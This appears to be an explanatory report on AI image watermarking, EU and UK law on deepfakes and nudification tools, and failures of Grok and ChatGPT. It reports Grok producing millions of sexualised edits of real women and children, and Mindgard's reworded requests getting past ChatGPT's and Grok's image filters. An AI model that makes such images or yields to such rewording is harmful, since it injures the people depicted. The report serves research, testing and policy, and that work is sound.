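OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3's pictures in 2024. According to its system card for Images 2.5, the company also applies SynthID in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced that the company also adds C2PA metadata to pictures from Nano Banana Pro, the model that refined the faces in Kim, Hwang and colleagues' test.

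*Indicator Watermarking* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared how other companies mark images. Meta had put visible labels, invisible watermarks and metadata on photorealistic pictures from its Meta AI chatbot. The institute found no image marking at xAI in November 2025. For Chinese companies such as Alibaba, it cited a 2025 national standard that requires explicit labels on AI-made content and specifies their position and size, but a legal requirement doesn't show that every picture has a label.

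Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux editor, has signed the EU's voluntary code on marking. So have Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a list from the European Commission (2026) that doesn't include xAI or Alibaba. The code can't do much about editors that people download, because a company may build marking into an open-weight model but doesn't control what people do with their copies.

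In November 2025, the public still had limited access to Google's detector for SynthID marks. By May 2026, people could check for them in Google Search, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported that Chrome would add the check within weeks. OpenAI opened its public checker the same month and gave developers access through its API in July, so a bank, for example, could check uploaded images automatically.

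Someone who doesn't know which company made a picture may still have to try several checkers. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each company's system by hand. Wider use of SynthID may reduce the problem. Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA are also working with Google on SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

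Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, worries that people will see so many overlapping labels that they struggle to find the context they need. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable. In September, OpenAI reported a rate of more than 3 billion pictures a week. At that rate, the company alone would mark 100 billion pictures in less than eight months, most of them ordinary. A viewer who sees the same label on a birthday card and a forged news photograph may soon stop noticing it. A label that described what had changed would help more, but that information is usually in the metadata, which is the easier mark to lose.

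### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to put machine-readable marks on their output and make it detectable as AI-made. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). That extension has ended. Pictures already in circulation before 2 August don't need marks, according to the law firm Cobalt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

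The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. A company that marks its pictures but offers no way to detect the marks does not comply. The marks must withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible, so the law doesn't demand a watermark that nobody can remove.

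The European Commission's exceptions to the marking requirement include minor cropping, sharpening, small colour corrections and blurring faces. Replacing or substantially changing a face requires a mark, as does removing an object if that changes the picture's meaning. Removing the rubbish bin from the garden photograph and making the light slightly warmer would probably be exempt, although OpenAI's systems would mark the result anyway.

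The exceptions may allow companies to leave some refined deepfakes unmarked. Suppose a user swaps a face with one program and asks a chatbot to sharpen the result. The chatbot's company didn't replace the face, and sharpening is on the list of minor edits. If the chatbot substantially changes the face while redrawing it, the duty to mark the picture should apply, but the Commission says this needs a case-by-case assessment. A company can avoid that assessment by marking every edited picture.

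The voluntary code is more specific than the law. According to IPTC, signatories promise to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offer a free way to detect them. They also agree to keep metadata marks, where feasible, when a user uploads a marked picture for editing. This could preserve evidence of an earlier AI edit as a picture passes from one service to another. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection systems work together, so that people no longer have to try every company's checker. Under the law, the technology should be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC says no current technology is all four.

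Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission only encourages social networks to preserve marks and make them identifiable, so a network could lose the metadata from an upload without breaching the marking duty.

A separate rule requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly, but it doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If someone makes a fake picture of a neighbour in their spare time, the image-editing tool's hidden mark may be the only one it has. The Commission says companies should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. This protects honest users' privacy, but it also means the neighbour can't rely on the mark to find out who made the picture.

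## Failures found in public chatbots, and the response

A watermark can show that AI made a picture, but the picture may spread widely before anyone checks. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Regulators responded by opening several investigations, but none of the main ones had produced a final decision by early December 2026.

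### Sexualised edits of real people with Grok

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes requests to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis and show them in sexual positions. One woman told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised" by such an edit, according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026).

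The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that it took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that gives:

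12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Because the sample is so large, sampling error could change the estimated total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Mistakes by the AI that classified the pictures, or a different definition of "sexualised", could change it much more.

Conger and colleagues, in a separate estimate for the New York Times, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The two estimates agree fairly well, and the 3 million total is higher mainly because it also includes images of men and children.

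CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* from the news aggregator Particle.news. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so the total of 3 million may overstate the number of non-consensual images. But even if nine in ten were consensual, about 300,000 non-consensual images would have been made in less than two weeks.

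Reuters journalists sent Grok a batch of 43 requests and got sexualised images in 29 cases, according to The Independent. In an earlier batch, Grok made such images in 17 cases after the journalists had told it the images would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, according to a copy of the Reuters story on LexisNexis. Filters that could stop such requests evidently existed, so xAI either didn't have them or didn't apply them to these edits.

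Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied the case under EU law, similarly argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That would be a very small team for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, though its size doesn't show which check was missing.

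### How X and xAI responded

xAI's first reply to the BBC was an automatic message that read "legacy media lies". Some news coverage treated a text by Grok as an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. As Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) points out, a user had asked Grok to write it, and xAI had posted nothing. The text said that xAI was reviewing the failure, but a chatbot can write such a sentence whether or not anyone at the company is doing so.

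On 9 January, X limited the editing feature to paying users but did not change what it would draw. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on using the feature to undress people in images. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the measures the next day but kept its investigation open.

Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature on its own site. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still available on Grok's platform. A company has to delete existing pictures as well as stop the image tool from making new ones.

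### Graphic pictures from ChatGPT

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, warned about violent and sexual pictures made by ChatGPT. According to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, ChatGPT titled one picture "Grim crime scene aftermath", and another showed a frightened young woman tied up and gagged. Others showed nudity and sexual posing. The people in the pictures were AI-generated adults.

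Mindgard's request did not explicitly ask for graphic violence or nudity, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). That would explain why a prompt filter passed the request, but not why the output check passed the finished pictures. Either the check missed them or OpenAI's rules allowed them. The rules might allow a fictional crime scene, but the nudity is harder to explain as permitted content.

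OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests. Mindgard replied that small changes to the wording still led to disturbing pictures, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). This would be expected if the fix dealt mainly with the request, because a user who finds another wording can still get any kind of picture that the output check allows. If OpenAI also changed the output check, that change did not fully work.

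An earlier failure is more worrying because it involved real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that the company discovered on 1 January that ChatGPT could produce sexualised pictures of real and invented people. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made with a different method.

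In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the request that exposed OpenAI's June weakness also worked on Grok, whose maker Axios calls SpaceXAI. Grok produced pictures of nude women and bloody body parts. Two separately built systems had the same weakness, which fits EditSafetyBench's finding that filters respond more to the wording of a request than to pictures.

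Mindgard's customers pay it to find weaknesses, so it benefits when a failure gets attention. That is a reason to be careful about its broader warnings, such as its researcher Garraghan's suggestion that more time might have produced worse pictures. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the pictures themselves, since journalists saw some of them. The reports don't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't use them to calculate how often an ordinary user would get such a picture.

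### A hijab and a dress

In October 2026, the Guardian tested ChatGPT and Grok on a picture of an AI-generated woman. Both chatbots removed her hijab when asked, but refused to remove her dress.

The refusals suggest that both chatbots recognised a request to undress someone. They applied a rule against nudity, which does not cover removing a woman's headscarf. A more accurate filter enforcing the same rule would give the same result, so the failure, if it is one, is in the rule.

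For a woman who wears a hijab in public, a picture of her without it can be a serious violation, and people have already used such pictures for harassment. RSN's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris* describes an X user who posted an edited image of Muslim women with a mocking comment. X's view count for it was more than 700,000, which may include repeat views by the same account. Other users had asked Grok to remove the head coverings from pictures that well-known women had posted of themselves on X.

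The woman in the Guardian's test was invented, so the test does not show that either chatbot would treat a real woman's photograph the same way. Nobody's consent was at stake, and an operator could reasonably allow more changes in that case. The cases on X involve real women, but they date from January, when Grok also carried out many requests to remove other clothes.

A better rule is hard to write. A ban on removing religious clothing from pictures of real people would also stop a woman who no longer wears a hijab from editing her own old photographs. The rule would have to depend on consent, so the chatbot would often need to ask about it. When a user is replying to a stranger's post on X, they almost certainly don't have permission, so refusing would be the safer default.

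### What small tests and large counts can establish

Journalists' tests are good at finding large differences between chatbots. Reuters got sexualised images from Grok in 67% of the 43 requests in its second batch. The true rate for similar requests could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%, but even 52% is far above the rate for the other chatbots, which refused every request.

Small tests often miss rare failures. A chatbot that failed on 1% of such requests would have a 65% chance (0.99⁴³) of getting through all 43 without a failure. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama therefore don't prove that those chatbots are reliable, as Mindgard's findings about ChatGPT confirm. Reuters also could not tell whether the lower rate in its second batch came from a change to Grok or from chance.

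OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts are large enough to detect rarer failures, while Mindgard is better able to find new ones. A company could combine the two approaches by adding each weakness that outsiders find to its fixed tests. It could then measure how often that weakness causes failures before and after the repair, instead of only stating that it had added safeguards.

Only the estimates for Grok measured what ordinary users received, which was possible because Grok's account posted its pictures publicly. ChatGPT's users normally get their pictures in private conversations, so no outside organisation can take a random sample of them. Much less is therefore known about the scale of ChatGPT's failure, and the lack of a similar count is not evidence that the number is small.

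### Investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the UK's Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. On 3 February the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI. It is examining whether they processed people's data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful edited images.

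According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the UK case against X was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without confirmation that the user was an adult. X corrected this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography without reaching a finding. It is now focusing on whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

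If Ofcom finds enough evidence of a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment services and advertisers to withdraw from it.

Ofcom's case concerns the platform, not the maker of the chatbot. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other and search results. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service needs age checks. The same picture could therefore come under the main safety duties when Grok's account posts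 it on X, but not when the Grok app shows it to one person.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, reported in July that Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK parliament, wanted a court order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into its chatbot, Grok. If the court agreed, an individual could make a chatbot company prevent a picture from being made, instead of only seeking its removal.

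The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because the chatbot is either part of X or closely connected to it. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could leave a built-in chatbot out of its risk report.

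### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has since placed a duty directly on the makers of image tools. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

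The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the scope of the ban in its recitals, which give the reasons for the law. A company may not offer a tool intended to make such material. The ban also covers general image tools, which is the part that matters for chatbots. A company may not offer one if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

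Under the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Examples include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, all parts of a typical safety stack. A regulator could judge whether a company had fallen behind the state of the art by comparing its chatbot with competitors, as Reuters did.

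A company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including ways around its safeguards. A company would therefore find it hard to ignore a report like Mindgard's if the pictures showed real people and fell within the ban. The June pictures of invented adults would fall outside the ban, because the rule on intimate images protects identifiable people.

The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the bikini edits made with Grok could therefore be outside the ban, even though CCDH may have counted them as sexualised. Edits that remove a hijab are also outside it. These limits do not apply to the separate ban on child sexual abuse material.

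The ban on intimate images also leaves out "mere enhancement". For example, improving the contrast of a sexual deepfake that a user uploads is exempt as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity. The ban therefore doesn't require a chatbot to refuse a neutral edit to this type of unsafe picture, which settles the earlier question for this one case. The exemption is easier to apply than a test of the user's purpose, but it lets a company improve a picture that it could not lawfully have made. An operator can still forbid such edits in its own rules.

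Organisations that use AI tools, which the AI Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a tool specifically to make the prohibited material. Criminal law is more likely to apply to people who make such pictures privately. In the UK, it has been illegal since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, according to Ofcom's February statement.

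### Enforcement in the first days

The ban had little visible effect at first. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, though the companies had known the date since at least July.

Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission had demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

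In June, one national regulator said the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office would divide the work, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The final regulation partly settles this by giving the Commission power over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. But assessing such a system is supposed to start with the platform's risk report, and X's reports did not mention Grok.

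Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best response when the EU has not vigorously enforced its existing rules. This argument is strong for Grok on X, because X already had duties under the Digital Services Act before the first picture appeared. It is weaker for small nudification websites, because the act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while the new ban applies to the maker of a tool however few users it has.

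### What platforms must do with the pictures

The main laws divide responsibility as follows.

| Law | Maker of the image tool | Platform that hosts the picture |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification tools | Must not offer a tool meant for such pictures, or one that foreseeably makes them without adequate safeguards | No duty for hosting alone |
| EU Digital Services Act | Covered if the tool is part of a platform or counts as one | Must assess and reduce risks if it is very large; no fixed deadline for removal |
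| UK Online Safety Act | Mostly not covered when a chatbot makes a picture for one user | Must assess risks, protect users from illegal pictures and remove them quickly |
| US Take It Down Act | No general duty to prevent such pictures | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US federal law, also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The Independent notes that the law could cover full nudity or explicit sex acts, but that Reuters neither requested nor received such pictures from Grok. Many bikini edits might therefore fall outside the law, as with the EU ban.

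*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK now also has a 48-hour limit. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

A 48-hour removal deadline helps the person in the picture, but it can't replace safeguards in the tool. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 in 48 hours. If X had removed each one exactly 48 hours after it appeared, about that many would have been online at any time. The actual number would probably have been higher, because the deadline starts only when someone asks for removal, and many people never learn that a picture of them exists.

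Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. This total includes search results for pages that may never have held a picture. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, that were still online.

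Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no illegal picture to report, which limits what removal can do. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover these pages, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to take more responsibility. That could affect small foreign websites that ignore a regulator but still need a way to take payments.
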